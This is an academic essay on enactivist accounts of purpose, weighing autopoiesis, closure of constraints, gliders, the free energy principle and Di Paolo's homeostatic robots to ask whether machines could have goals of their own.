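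Froese and Ziemke recommend autopoiesis as a criterion because it depends on what kind of system something is, not on how it behaves or where it came from. Di Paolo and colleagues likewise reject built-in values, even those built in by evolution. By these standards, a thermostat lacks goals of its own because it does not produce itself, and it would lack them even if nobody had designed it. This answers the objection about evolution, but it also means that enactivists can't deny machines goals on the grounds that people design them.

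### Something at stake and something to aim at

Jonas inferred directly from the threat of extinction that an organism is "concerned in existing". But an organism can have something at stake without having a goal. A man with an undiagnosed tumour has a great deal at stake, but he does not have the goal of getting rid of it. People can also have goals that do nothing for their own survival, such as planting an oak for others to enjoy in 200 years.

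Di Paolo and colleagues accept that goals do not always serve survival. They say that even if metabolism explains a smoker's addiction, smoking is not about survival in the way that breathing is. They define value as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a precarious, self-sustaining process that generates an identity, and this process need not be metabolism. They also ask whether there could be genuine values without autopoiesis and list this among the "big mysteries" that remain.

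An enactivist could still hold that only beings with something at stake can have goals, whatever those goals are about. On this view, someone can plant an oak for future generations only because she is a living being to whom things matter. This fits the intuition that a torpedo does not really want anything. But a simple homing torpedo lacks more than a metabolism. It cannot weigh one goal against another, learn from a failed attempt or give up the chase for something more important. Someone who denies that it has goals may be responding to any of these deficits, so the torpedo provides little evidence that precariousness in particular is what matters.

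### How much feedback can explain

Sachs agrees with Jonas about cybernetics but thinks Jonas was wrong to doubt that any kind of circular causation could explain purpose. In a torpedo, information travels around a fixed structure. The loop steers the torpedo but does not build or repair its sensors, rudder or hull. An early cybernetic paper, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, called considerations of energy in such circuits "immaterial". In a cell, by contrast, the loop uses energy to maintain its own parts. Sachs calls the cell's circular causation constitutional and the torpedo's informational.

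A constitutional loop still needs something like feedback to steer, and adaptivity is itself a way of correcting errors. Froese and Ziemke grant that purposeful behaviour requires some form of feedback, but add that the standard for correcting errors must come from the system's production of itself.

The best argument that feedback is enough is that an engineer can find out what a torpedo is pursuing by experiment, without appealing to anything more. The torpedo changes course when she moves the source of the noise, but not if she has blocked its sensors. The result does not depend on what anyone wants. A torpedo that picks up the propellers of the submarine that fired it may turn around and pursue them, though nobody who built or launched it wanted that. Feedback can also explain how an animal pursues a goal that is bad for its own survival, which enactivists have difficulty explaining.

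For Rosenblueth and colleagues, an object can behave purposefully only if it supplies the energy for its behaviour itself. Their account therefore does not apply to everything that reliably ends up in one place. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever somebody releases it, but it gets its energy from being lifted.

The drawback is that a self-powered machine with the simplest feedback has a goal, although only in a thin sense that involves no concern. Enactivists cannot easily dismiss this sense as too thin, because if they give up Jonas's appeal to experience, the purposes they can attribute to bacteria involve no concern either.

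But enactivists can better explain why it can be a mistake to pursue the wrong thing. A torpedo that chases a noisemaker towed by a ship as a decoy is doing what its feedback loop requires, and it is wrong only in relation to what the sailors who fired it wanted. A bacterium that swims towards a chemical it cannot digest goes hungry, whatever anyone wants. Its self-maintenance therefore gives us a reason to call the pursuit itself a mistake, whereas the torpedo's feedback loop gives us a reason to call it a failure only if the torpedo misses the noisemaker. A defender of feedback can accept this and say that the torpedo has a goal but gains nothing by reaching it.

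## Candle flames and simulated cells: where the criteria draw the line

A candle flame, unlike a torpedo, helps keep itself in existence. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) quotes the philosopher Mark Bickhard's account of how. The flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, and its heat turns wax into a steady supply of fuel vapour. The hot gas rises, pulling in fresh oxygen and carrying off the waste. Hardly anyone thinks a flame has a purpose, so it is a good test of whether the enactivists' criteria are too broad.

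The flame does well on Di Paolo and Thompson's test for autonomy. Burning needs vapour and oxygen. Its heat produces the vapour and makes the surrounding gas rise, which draws in the oxygen. Each process stops without the others, so the flame is both operationally closed and precarious.

Enactivists can reply that the flame isn't adaptive. It does nothing about a shrinking supply of wax, whereas a hungry bacterium changes how it swims. This is a good reason to deny that a flame makes sense of anything. But Weber and Varela derived an organism's basic purpose from self-production alone, before Di Paolo added adaptivity, so they would need another reason to deny that the flame has such a purpose. They could say that the flame has no membrane, but then they would have to explain why a membrane matters to purpose.

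### Constraints that maintain one another

Mossio and Bich's answer relies on the organisational approach's distinction between processes and the constraints that channel them. Usually the process does not help produce the constraint. A rolling ball, for example, does not make the slope that steers it. In a steam engine, the cylinder and piston turn heat into work, but none of that work goes into building cylinders. An organism, by contrast, uses some of its work to rebuild the structures that made the work possible. Closure of constraints also requires these structures to depend on one another.

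Here is a much simplified cell next to a lit candle:

| Constraint | What it does | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell: membrane | Keeps the cell's contents together | Fatty molecules that the enzymes produce |
| Cell: enzymes | Turn food into building materials and usable energy | Ribosomes, which build new enzymes |
| Cell: ribosomes | Join amino acids into proteins | Enzymes, and proteins that ribosomes made earlier |
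| Candle: wick | Draws up melted wax | Nothing; the flame slowly burns it |
| Candle: wax cup | Holds the melted wax | Partly the flame, as the rising air cools the rim |
| Candle: column of hot gas | Draws in oxygen | The burning that it feeds |

If a poison disables the cell's ribosomes, the enzymes keep working for a while, but nothing replaces them as they wear out. The supply of membrane parts then fails, the membrane leaks, and the cell's contents drift apart. The flame also goes out without its wick, but it never did anything to maintain the wick, which a candlemaker supplied.

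The wax cup is a harder case because, as Michael Faraday pointed out in his lectures on the candle, the flame forms the cup itself, by melting the middle while the air it draws up keeps the rim cool. Mossio and Bich's treatment of rivers suggests an answer. They argue that the water cycle would continue even if a river didn't dig its own bed, because the slope of the ground is enough. Similarly, a candle without a proper cup drips and gutters but usually still burns.

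That leaves the column of hot gas, which the flame does produce and does need. Physicists call this column, like a hurricane, a dissipative structure, meaning an ordered pattern that lasts only while energy flows through it. According to Bickhard and others, such structures help to maintain themselves because they produce at least one of the constraints that keep them going. Their opponents reply that the outside conditions already determine everything the pattern does. They say that the gas has to move this way given the wax, the wick and the air, and that anyone who calls the pattern self-maintaining is projecting something onto it.

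Mossio and Bich report the dispute as unsettled, but they had defended the first view elsewhere, and they accept that if dissipative structures constrain themselves, they have intrinsic teleology. They add that a flame would be only minimally teleological, since it has a single constraint and no division of labour, and outside conditions determine most of what it does. A flame's organisation does differ from an organism's in these ways, but if one self-maintaining constraint is enough for a purpose, then a flame has a purpose. People who find this absurd have a reason to doubt that self-maintenance is enough.

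Mossio and Bich also allow that, in principle, symbioses or whole ecosystems could have closure, and an ecosystem that had it would be as teleological as an organism. They know of no clear case of closure in non-living chemistry, and they expect that any chemical network complex enough to achieve it would be borderline alive.

### A cell on a grid

A computer model can resemble a cell more closely than a flame does, although nothing in it burns or eats. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, simulated an autopoietic system simpler than any living cell. It runs on a square grid, where units of substrate and a few catalysts move about at random. There are three basic rules:

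1. If a catalyst is next to two adjacent units of substrate, they combine into one "link" and leave an empty space behind.
2. Links that meet can bond into a chain, and a chain can close into a ring.
3. At each step, every link has a small chance of disintegrating back into substrate.

Bonded links stay where they are. Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links can't. If a ring closes around a catalyst, substrate seeps in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the links can't get out. When a link in the ring disintegrates, one of the free links inside can drift into the gap and bond there, so the ring lasts while its material changes.

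It takes about ten links to enclose any space. The chance of disintegration has to be below about 1 in 100 per step, because repair depends on links drifting at random to the right place. Varela and his co-authors also noted that stopping the program with a ring in place would leave a crystal, with the same arrangement but no production.

McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies between the model's published algorithm and its published results. When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model, they discovered from unpublished source code that the original description had left out an essential rule, which stops links from bonding to each other near an existing chain. Without this rule, the links inside the ring tend to bond together and are no longer free to fill gaps. Self-repairing rings do form spontaneously when the rule is included.

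The catalyst is a more serious weakness. Nothing in the model produces it, and it never decays. Varela and colleagues give a six-point key for recognising autopoietic systems, and the last point makes an exception for permanent components that help to produce the others. But although the ring depends on the catalyst's links for repairs and keeps them close enough to use, the catalyst would make links even if no ring had ever closed. In this respect it resembles the candle's wick. A modeller could add rules by which catalysts decay and the system replaces them, so this is a limit of the 1974 model and not of simulation in general.

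### Does self-production have to be physical?

The 1974 paper held that the simulated rings are autopoietic within their own universe. Maturana and Varela nevertheless reserved the word "living" for autopoiesis in physical space, and Varela later wrote that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution". In a note on physicality, Di Paolo sets out the resulting dilemma. Trivial patterns in cellular automata qualify as autopoietic if autopoiesis can be purely formal, but a theory that requires it to be physical must explain what physicality adds.

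Some patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway, are trivial. A square on the grid stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. Four squares in a two-by-two block therefore keep one another on. If someone switches one off, the other three bring it back at the next step, but if someone switches off two, the whole block vanishes. The block maintains itself, repairs damage and can die, but few people would say it has a purpose.

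Randall Beer has studied a richer case, the glider, since his 2004 paper *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*. A glider is a group of five squares in Conway's Game of Life that changes shape and reappears after four steps, one square further along the diagonal. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul treat each application of Conway's rules to a square as a process that switches the square on or off or leaves it unchanged. They traced which processes enable which others and found 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Thirty-two of the processes produce only waste, which nothing in the glider depends on, and the other 320 form a closed network.

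Beer and colleagues could then calculate the glider's viability set exactly by considering every possible state of the 78 squares that contain the glider and its immediate surroundings, about 3 × 10²³ in all. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of these states have a glider in the middle, and it survives the next step in only about 1 in 800 of those. Although Conway chose the rules, nobody chose this limit on the glider's survival, and enactivists said a thermostat lacks a limit of this kind. The glider is also fragile, and Beer and Di Paolo (2023) use it in *The theoretical foundations of enaction* to illustrate three kinds of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic.

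*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* separates the disturbances that destroy a glider from those it survives, often by changing shape or direction. But the glider doesn't detect danger and move away from it, so it fails Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity. The requirement doesn't exclude every formal pattern, because patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, and a large enough one could presumably detect threats and avoid them. Gaul (2025) has extended the analysis of the glider to a broader class of automata.

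Enactivists who want to exclude all such patterns therefore have to say what physicality adds. An obvious candidate is metabolism. Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses of the word:

- **Dependence on energy.** The biologist Tom Ray's self-copying programs, which compete for computer memory, have a metabolism in this sense, since they vanish if someone pulls the plug.
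- **A store of energy of one's own, which one spends on behaviour.** This admits some battery-powered robots but excludes virtual creatures, whose energy levels are only numbers.
- **The use of energy to build and maintain one's own body.** This excludes both.

In a longer version of the paper, Boden discusses the computer game *Creatures*, whose inhabitants had a virtual biochemistry of 255 chemicals and could starve or poison themselves, but says "there is no actual glucose" in them. She thinks biology gives us no reason to settle for either of the weaker senses, and concludes that nothing in a purely virtual world can be alive. But someone can accept that a virtual creature isn't alive and still ask why only living things can have purposes.

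Closure of constraints provides a better answer. A real membrane holds molecules in, but in a simulated ring the catalyst stays where it is because the processor applies a rule. The processor and memory do the constraining, and no ring or glider builds or repairs them. On this view, being physical matters because only a physical structure can do the work of maintaining the structures it depends on. It doesn't have to be made of carbon or have any particular chemistry.

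Christopher Langton, who named the field of artificial life, described life as a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. Someone who agrees could reply that Conway's rules are the glider's physics, and that real cells don't maintain the laws of physics either. But Conway's rules run on a computer, which needs maintenance that the glider does nothing to provide, while the laws of physics need no maintenance at all.

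### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle applies to far more than cells and gliders. It starts from the fact that anything that persists as a distinct thing spends most of its time in a small range of its possible states. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that a system's senses are in state *s*, the "surprise" of that state is −ln *p*(*s*), which is large when the state is improbable. The free energy is

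$$F = -\ln p(s) + D$$

where *D* measures the error in the system's implicit estimate of what is going on outside it. *D* is never negative, so a system that keeps *F* low also avoids surprising states. The principle describes any persisting system as if it did this, and so as if it acted to stay within its expected states.

Some supporters of the principle present it as a mathematical version of autopoiesis. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying Down a Forking Path*, object that it leaves out what is distinctive about autopoiesis. The principle separates a system from its surroundings by a "Markov blanket", a set of variables whose values, once known, leave the inside and the outside with no further information about each other. This statistical relation can hold even if the system doesn't produce its own boundary the way a cell produces its membrane.

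They also object that the principle assumes a steady state, in which the probabilities of the system's states stay the same over time. But as organisms develop and learn, they change which variables matter and how those variables affect one another, so a tadpole's expected states, for example, would be a poor guide for a frog.

Friston and colleagues have since published a version that largely meets the second objection. *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things* (2023) describes the probable paths of a system through time without requiring a steady state. It also distinguishes stones from animals by dividing systems into kinds, only some of which behave as if they inferred their own actions. The objection about production remains, because the new version still starts with a blanket without requiring the system to make it. Supporters can reply that the principle, like the laws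 of motion, was never meant to pick out living things.

That reply is reasonable, but it means the principle can't settle which systems have goals of their own. An expected state isn't necessarily a goal either. A man who has been ill for most of his life is usually in pain, so on a simple reading of the principle, pain is his expected state and recovery would be surprising. Supporters would say that the relevant probabilities are those for healthy human beings. They would then need a reason to prefer those probabilities to the man's own. An enactivist could at least offer one by pointing to what keeps him alive.

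### Does anyone benefit?

In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) argues that neither autopoiesis nor closure of constraints explains purpose, because a purpose has to be good for someone. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of more A. The set keeps producing itself, but no one benefits, because the new molecules are not the old ones and "the set" is only an abstraction. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets because they do not form their own boundary. García-Valdecasas finds this somewhat arbitrary, since Varela had said that the process matters, not the materials. This criticism seems unfair, because Varela considered producing a boundary part of the process.

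García-Valdecasas has two further objections to closure of constraints. The first is that structures can depend on one another without forming a single individual, and without an individual there is nothing that can benefit. The second is that being necessary for something is different from having it as a purpose. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulating blood, but heart attacks are not their purpose.

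Mossio and Bich can answer the point about hearts by saying that circulation is part of the closed network, because it helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart, while heart attacks are not. They can also say that the network is the individual, since its parts last only as long as they maintain one another, and that it benefits from whatever helps it persist. García-Valdecasas can still ask why persisting is a benefit and not merely a result.

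García-Valdecasas's own solution is the "autogen", a hypothetical molecular system proposed by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. It consists of molecules that speed up one another's production, as A, B and C do, and a by-product that assembles itself into a shell, like the protein coat of a virus. Without the shell, the reactions would run until they had used up their raw materials, as a flame uses up its candle. The shell encloses the molecules and stops the reactions before that happens. If it later breaks open where there are more raw materials, the reactions start again and produce a new shell. García-Valdecasas argues that the reactions and the shell's assembly together preserve an individual, which benefits from them.

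Unlike a flame, the autogen limits its own consumption. But García-Valdecasas's argument, like the one it is meant to replace, leaves unclear why reaching the goal is good for the system. It defines the autogen's target as the state in which its capacities for self-repair and self-regulation are maintained, which closely resembles Mossio and Bich's identification of a system's goal with the conditions of its existence. An intact autogen can also sit inert until something breaks it. If it still has a purpose, then Jonas was wrong to think that only a being that must keep acting to stay in existence can have one.

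## A robot that adapts to inverted vision

Some enactivists think that a way of behaving can sustain itself, as the physical structure of a flame or a living cell does. If they are right, a robot might have purposes of its own without a metabolism. Di Paolo has explored this idea by returning to an experiment from 2000, in which he swapped the left and right light sensors of simulated robots to see whether they could learn to approach lights again.

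### Swapping the sensors

Suppose a robot turns towards whichever of its two sensors receives more light. If someone swaps the sensors, a light on the left activates the circuit for turning right, so the robot turns away from the light.

Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, controlled his robots with a small network of artificial neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and produces an activity between 0 and 1. The connections into a neuron change only when its activity leaves a set range. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, give the rule they used in a later robot of the same kind:

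$$\Delta w = \eta \, z_{\text{pre}} \, p(z_{\text{post}})$$

Here *w* is the strength of a connection, *z*<sub>pre</sub> the activity of the sending neuron, *z*<sub>post</sub> the activity of the receiving neuron, and *η* a constant. The function *p* is zero as long as the receiving neuron stays within its range. Suppose the range is 0.2 to 0.8, *η* is 0.1 and the sending neuron's activity is 0.5. If the receiving neuron's activity is 0.7, the connection stays the same. If it rises to 0.9, where *p* is, say, −0.5, the connection weakens by 0.025 at each step, which tends to bring the activity back down.

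An evolutionary algorithm produced the robots by selecting for those that approached a long series of lights while keeping their neurons within range. None of them had inverted vision during this process.

When Di Paolo swapped the sensors, the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases this drove their neurons out of range, and the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, robots approached lights again. They also eventually adapted when he drastically altered the strength of their motors or sensors.

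Some robots recovered even though the rule for changing connections doesn't refer to light. Di Paolo and Iizuka explain that in some of the robots that evolve this way, but not all, good performance and internal stability depend on each other. Such a robot's neurons stay in range because it is approaching lights. When it fails to approach them, its neurons leave the range and settle again only once it has found a way of moving that brings it back to the lights. In a robot without this link, the neurons could stay in range after the swap. If they did, its connections would not change, and it would go on avoiding lights.

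Di Paolo later compared robots with and without internal regulation in *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators*. The regulated robots had networks whose neurons oscillate and keep their average activity constant whatever signals they receive. These robots coped with swapped sensors, while those without the regulation were much less robust. This supports the general idea that internal regulation helps a robot withstand disruption. But the oscillators regulate themselves in a different way, so the comparison doesn't show that the rule for changing connections caused the recovery in 2000.

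The idea behind the robot comes from the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who called a system "ultrastable" if it reacts to disturbances and can also change the way it reacts. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) argues that ultrastable systems reorganise themselves to preserve internal norms, which would bring Ashby close to the enactivists. This is plausible for an animal, which dies if its body temperature rises or falls too far. But when one of the robot's neurons leaves its range, the only consequence is that some connections change, because Di Paolo wrote a rule that changes them. The robot would have lasted just as long if he had chosen a different range.

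### People in goggles

People adapt to inverted vision too. In the 1890s, as *Visual adaptation* describes, the psychologist George Stratton spent eight days wearing goggles that rotated his view by 180 degrees. At first everything looked upside down, and he found it easier to use his hands without looking. By the last two days, the conflict between his hands and his eyes had largely gone. A 2013 paper by Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, excerpted in New Savanna's *Visual adaptation to an inverted visual field* (2022), reports that other people have even relearned to ride a bicycle in inverting goggles, though most studies of such recoveries are qualitative. Psychologists still disagree about whether the world ever comes to look upright again.

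Several studies have found that this adaptation depends on activity. For example, people wearing prism goggles, which shift the whole view to one side, usually adapt much less when they watch someone else move their arm than when they move it themselves. Di Paolo's robot also has to move to recover, because what its sensors pick up depends on where it goes.

*Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the robot doesn't learn anything from its experience. If someone swaps the sensors back, the network should in theory return to its original state, as if nothing had happened. But many different sets of connections might keep the neurons within range, so the robot could end up with a different set each time. The paper also allows that the robot might take more or less time to readapt. If it adapted faster the second time, as people in prism goggles often do, its experience would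 have had a lasting effect.

Enactivists find it most interesting that the goggles did not endanger Stratton's life. He could have taken them off, or let other people feed him for a week. Reaching for a cup and missing it was still a failure, and he recovered from it, so the norm he failed to meet was not simply to stay alive.

He surely wanted the cup, but that explanation doesn't help an enactivist who hopes to explain where wants come from. Some enactivists have therefore looked for norms in the habits themselves.

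### Can a habit have norms of its own?

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed. Each time a pianist plays, she strengthens the nerve connections and muscles she uses. She may also buy a better piano or set aside an hour a day. All of this makes her more likely to play again. If she stops, the skill gradually fades. Her habit is a little like a living cell, since it lasts only because of activity that it helps bring about.

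The river is a poor comparison because, as Mossio and Bich noted, water would run downhill even if it had never dug a bed. Many habitual actions would likewise happen without the habit. A man who eats breakfast every day does so partly out of habit, but if he lost the habit, hunger would soon make him eat. The argument works best for habits that nothing else would sustain.

A habit of that kind seems to have a norm of its own, by which circumstances are good if they allow the habit to recur. This can conflict with what is good for the body, as when a man sustains a habit of picking at a wound and so prevents it from healing. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits might be "higher forms of autonomous identities beyond the organismic self".

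Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". In their view, an agent needs a web of habits that depend on one another, so that each can help or harm the rest. For example, a child who learns to walk can carry things and reach shelves, which lets her form new habits, and these give her more reasons to walk.

This matters for machines because a robot could also have a web of habits. Di Paolo's robot seems to have a simple self-sustaining habit. Approaching lights keeps its neurons in range, so its connections stay as they are and it keeps approaching lights. But this loop isn't precarious in the enactivists' sense. The robot's connections don't fade with disuse, so someone could stop the simulation for a year and restart it with the habit intact, whereas a pianist who didn't play for a year would get worse.

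### How not to give a robot its own goals

Di Paolo and Iizuka describe two simulated agents that seem to choose their own goals, and they use one as a warning. This agent moves left and right beneath falling objects. It catches circles and avoids diamonds if an external signal is 0, and does the reverse if the signal is 1. The best agent of this kind succeeded more than 85% of the time.

At this stage the experimenters choose the agent's goal. They then replace the external signal with a circuit of two neurons. The circuit oscillates until the sensors pick up an object, then settles on a high or low output, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now catches one circle and avoids the next. Its choice depends on both its internal state and its surroundings, and an observer might call it capricious.

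Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that this makes the agent autonomous. The circuit could just as well be in another room, sending instructions by remote control. The agent would behave exactly as before, but it would be obvious that something else was controlling it. They conclude that "autonomy is not a function", meaning that an engineer can't make a system autonomous by adding a component that chooses goals, or even by spreading that function across the whole network. Autonomy depends on how the system is organised and how it reorganises itself.

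The remote control alone does not quite prove this. If surgeons moved part of a woman's brain to another room and connected it to the rest by radio, her wants would presumably still be hers. It matters more that the circuit has so little to do with the rest of the agent. The rest of the network learned to catch shapes before the circuit existed and would still catch them without it, and nothing that happens to the agent afterwards changes how the circuit works, whereas the part of the woman's brain developed together with the rest of her.

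Di Paolo and Iizuka's other agent is a wheeled robot with separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, and no component for choosing goals. Its neurons have two ranges in which their connections stay the same. The evolutionary algorithm, which favoured neither light, selected robots whose neurons stayed in one range while approaching A and in the other while approaching B. Di Paolo and Iizuka then presented both lights together 100 times in random positions. The robot approached B for the first 25 presentations, switched to A for about 35, and later switched again.

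To test how firm these preferences were, Di Paolo and Iizuka restarted the robot from its states at different points in the sequence and varied the positions of the lights. From its state at presentation 20, it went to B almost wherever they put the lights, and from its state at 50 it nearly always went to A. At 25 and 95, its choice depended on the positions. The robot alternates between commitment to one light and openness to either. They compare this to someone who ignores the noise outside while absorbed in a book, but on putting it down hears a car horn, looks out of the window and decides to do some gardening. Robots that evolve to seek a single goal, by contrast, tend to stay near it.

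This is a better model of having preferences, but Di Paolo and Iizuka say that the robot is not yet autonomous, for three main reasons:

- **The ranges are arbitrary.** The designers fixed them, whereas in an autonomous system they would develop through the system's own history.
- **Light has little to do with what the robot needs.** Selection linked the lights to the ranges, but it could have linked something else to them. An animal's need for food and its search for food are much more closely connected, because its metabolism fuels the search and depends on the result.
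- **Little about the robot is precarious.** Its body, its sensors and the layout of its network would last whatever it did.

All three also apply to the robot from 2000. Di Paolo and Iizuka don't consider this a failure, because they built the models to clarify what autonomy is, not to produce it.

### An infant looking in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama try to say what it takes for behaviour to have a goal. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards, as a marble moves towards the bottom of a bowl. A goal can't simply be an attractor, because then any state in which a system ended up would count as its goal. No system could ever fail to reach its goal, and the ultimate goal of every organism would be to die.

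Barandiaran and Rama's solution is to consider each goal in relation to the agent's other goals. Someone at a party wants ginger ale. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, so she tries a shop and then a café. If she couldn't get any, she would give up the ginger ale and look for some other way to enjoy the party. They require that the goal shapes the behaviour from the start, that the agent can compensate for disturbances and get around obstacles, and that success or failure affects what it does next. The agent moves on to something else if it succeeds, and adjusts its approach, tries another or abandons the goal if it fails.

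They apply this to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget observed in infants. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it each time. Then the experimenter hides it in place B, again in full view. After a few seconds, infants between about 8 and 12 months old often search in A. Some repeat the mistake over five to seven trials.

Infants of this age don't make the error reliably when they only have to look at the right place rather than reach, so the infant hasn't simply missed where the toy went. Habit seems to explain much of the error. The more often infants have searched in A, the more likely they are to make the mistake. They do much better if they sit to search in A and then stand to search in B. In another experiment, infants who had been reaching to their left for A moved to the other side of the table, where B was on their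 left. They kept reaching to the left and found the toy.

Barandiaran and Rama describe the error as a failure of coordination. The memory of reaching pulls the infant towards A, and the memory of seeing the toy pulls it towards B. Judged only by the reaching habit, going to A is a success, because the habit has recurred. It is a mistake only because the infant was reaching to get the toy. There is fairly good evidence that infants do want the toy. After searching in the wrong place, they look at the adults more, which suggests they had expected to find it.

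This explains why searching in A is a mistake if the infant wants the toy, but not why wanting the toy, rather than the habit of reaching, sets the standard. For Barandiaran and Rama, every goal is ultimately a means of maintaining the whole web of habits. But missing a toy hardly threatens an infant's web of habits. Barandiaran and Rama even cite research suggesting that more flexible behaviour can't develop without such errors. If so, the mistake helps the infant develop, but it is still a mistake. And when a baby learns to walk and soon stops crawling, her old web of habits doesn't survive, but she hasn't failed. Their account explains how one goal depends on another much better than it explains why all other goals should depend on self-maintenance.

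### Does a web of habits need a living body?

Barandiaran and Rama say that the goals of artefacts come from designers or users. But they do not list metabolism among their requirements for goal-directed behaviour, and a robot can already meet some of those requirements. When Di Paolo's robot of 2000 fails, its connections change until it succeeds. It has no other goals to switch to, but an engineer could build a robot with many goals, some of them means to others. Barandiaran and Rama can exclude such a robot only by relying on their further condition that the web of habits must be precarious.

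An engineer could try to meet this condition too, by adding one line to Di Paolo's program that weakened the robot's connections when unused. Its habits would then fade as a pianist's do. It seems implausible that one line of code could turn borrowed purposes into real ones. Enactivists can reply, as with the glider, that the computer's memory would still hold the connections in place and that the robot's habits do nothing to maintain that memory. This reply wouldn't exclude a robot whose physical connections grew stronger with use and decayed without it. Such a robot still wouldn't produce its own body, but its habits would help maintain the structures they depend on.

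Froese and Ziemke held that only an autonomous system can have purposes of its own, and they recommended self-production as the criterion. They objected that a researcher chose the quantity Parisi's thirsty robot regulates, and the same objection applies to Di Paolo's robot. But if a web of habits can be autonomous, a system could meet their requirement of autonomy without producing its own body. Di Paolo and Iizuka worded their definition of autonomy to allow for this. They see no contradiction in artificial autonomy, as long as the designer creates the conditions in which a system can form an identity and leaves the rest to the system. They say it is "still an open question" whether this can happen without physical self-construction.

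An enactivist who still requires a living body has to explain what metabolism contributes to habits. Di Paolo and Iizuka say it enables forms of value without fully determining them. If it enables them only by supplying energy and keeping the nerves working, a battery and a maintenance crew could do the same for a robot. If instead nothing can matter to a creature unless its life is at stake, habits have no norms of their own, and the pianist's playing can go well or badly only because she is alive.

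The goggles experiment can't show which of these views is right. Stratton's clumsiness didn't put his life at risk, but he was alive throughout, and so far every creature known to have a web of precarious habits has also had a metabolism. A robot with such habits but no metabolism would let us study the habits on their own. Even then, relearning how to find lights wouldn't show whether finding them mattered to the robot, because Di Paolo's robot can already relearn this.

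## Machines built to need energy and repair

Enactivists hold that a machine has no goals of its own, however capable it becomes, if its existence does not depend on its own activity. They do not rule out goals in a machine that sustains itself. In his 2005 paper on adaptivity, Di Paolo left open whether artificial intentionality is possible without a fully metabolising robot.

Several groups have tried to build machines with needs, but they mean different things by a need. Three hypothetical robots, each of which has to keep its energy above zero, illustrate the differences. In the first, energy is a number in a program, and a rule written by the programmer ends the run when the number reaches zero. The second has a real battery. When the battery is flat, the robot stops without needing a rule to stop it, but its body is intact and will work again after a recharge. The third uses its energy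 to rebuild its own parts as they wear out, so if it goes without energy for long, its body breaks down and recharging can't restart it. Only the third has a metabolism in Boden's strictest sense.

### Two principles for building an enactive machine

Froese and Ziemke turned their two requirements for agency into design principles. A system must be capable of "generating its own systemic identity", and it must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, a limit it has to stay within.

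Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making a robot. If an engineer specifies the robot, the engineer rather than the robot has generated its identity. Evolutionary algorithms have the same problem, since they need individuals to select from, and somebody has to specify those at least roughly. Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers should design an environment in which an agent forms itself and then produces the desired behaviour. They expect such an agent to be unusually robust, because a self-producing system maintains its own regulating mechanism, while an ordinary regulator such as a thermostat maintains only the temperature of the room.

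The ban on direct design goes further than the principle requires. If a chemist assembled a working cell molecule by molecule, she would have designed it directly, but it would produce itself from then on. The ban may still be good practical advice, because nobody knows how to specify such a system in full.

The limit in the second principle can come from a designer or from the system's own self-production. Engineers can already build systems with a limit set by a designer, such as Di Paolo's light-seeking robot, but that limit has no necessary connection with the robot's existence. If the limit has to come from self-production, the engineer must first solve the hard problem of building a system that produces itself. In 2009 Froese and Ziemke wrote that nobody had yet made a system that met both principles in this stricter sense. The closest they found was a simulated cell that drifted towards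 its raw material because its membrane broke and mended more often on the far side, but the cell could not regulate this drift.

### Numbers called hunger and pain

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The designer normally attaches the reward to a task, such as winning a game. A theory that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2011, which *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) cites, attaches it to the agent's internal state instead. In the simplest case, with one internal variable *h* and an ideal level *h*\*, the reward for an action is

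$$r = |h^* - h_{\text{before}}| - |h^* - h_{\text{after}}|$$

Suppose the ideal level is 10 and a meal adds 3. An agent at level 4 moves from 6 below the ideal to 3 below it, and earns a reward of 3. An agent at level 9 moves from 1 below the ideal to 2 above it, and earns −1. The same meal is good for one agent and bad for the other, which resembles what enactivists say about sugar and bacteria.

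Engineers had tried similar ideas earlier. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes a system by Gadanho and Hallam in which a robot's hunger rose when it lacked resources, its pain with collisions, its restlessness when it made no progress, and its temperature with heavy motor use. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) reports that a robot balanced two conflicting needs better than a conventional mechanism with a fixed threshold.

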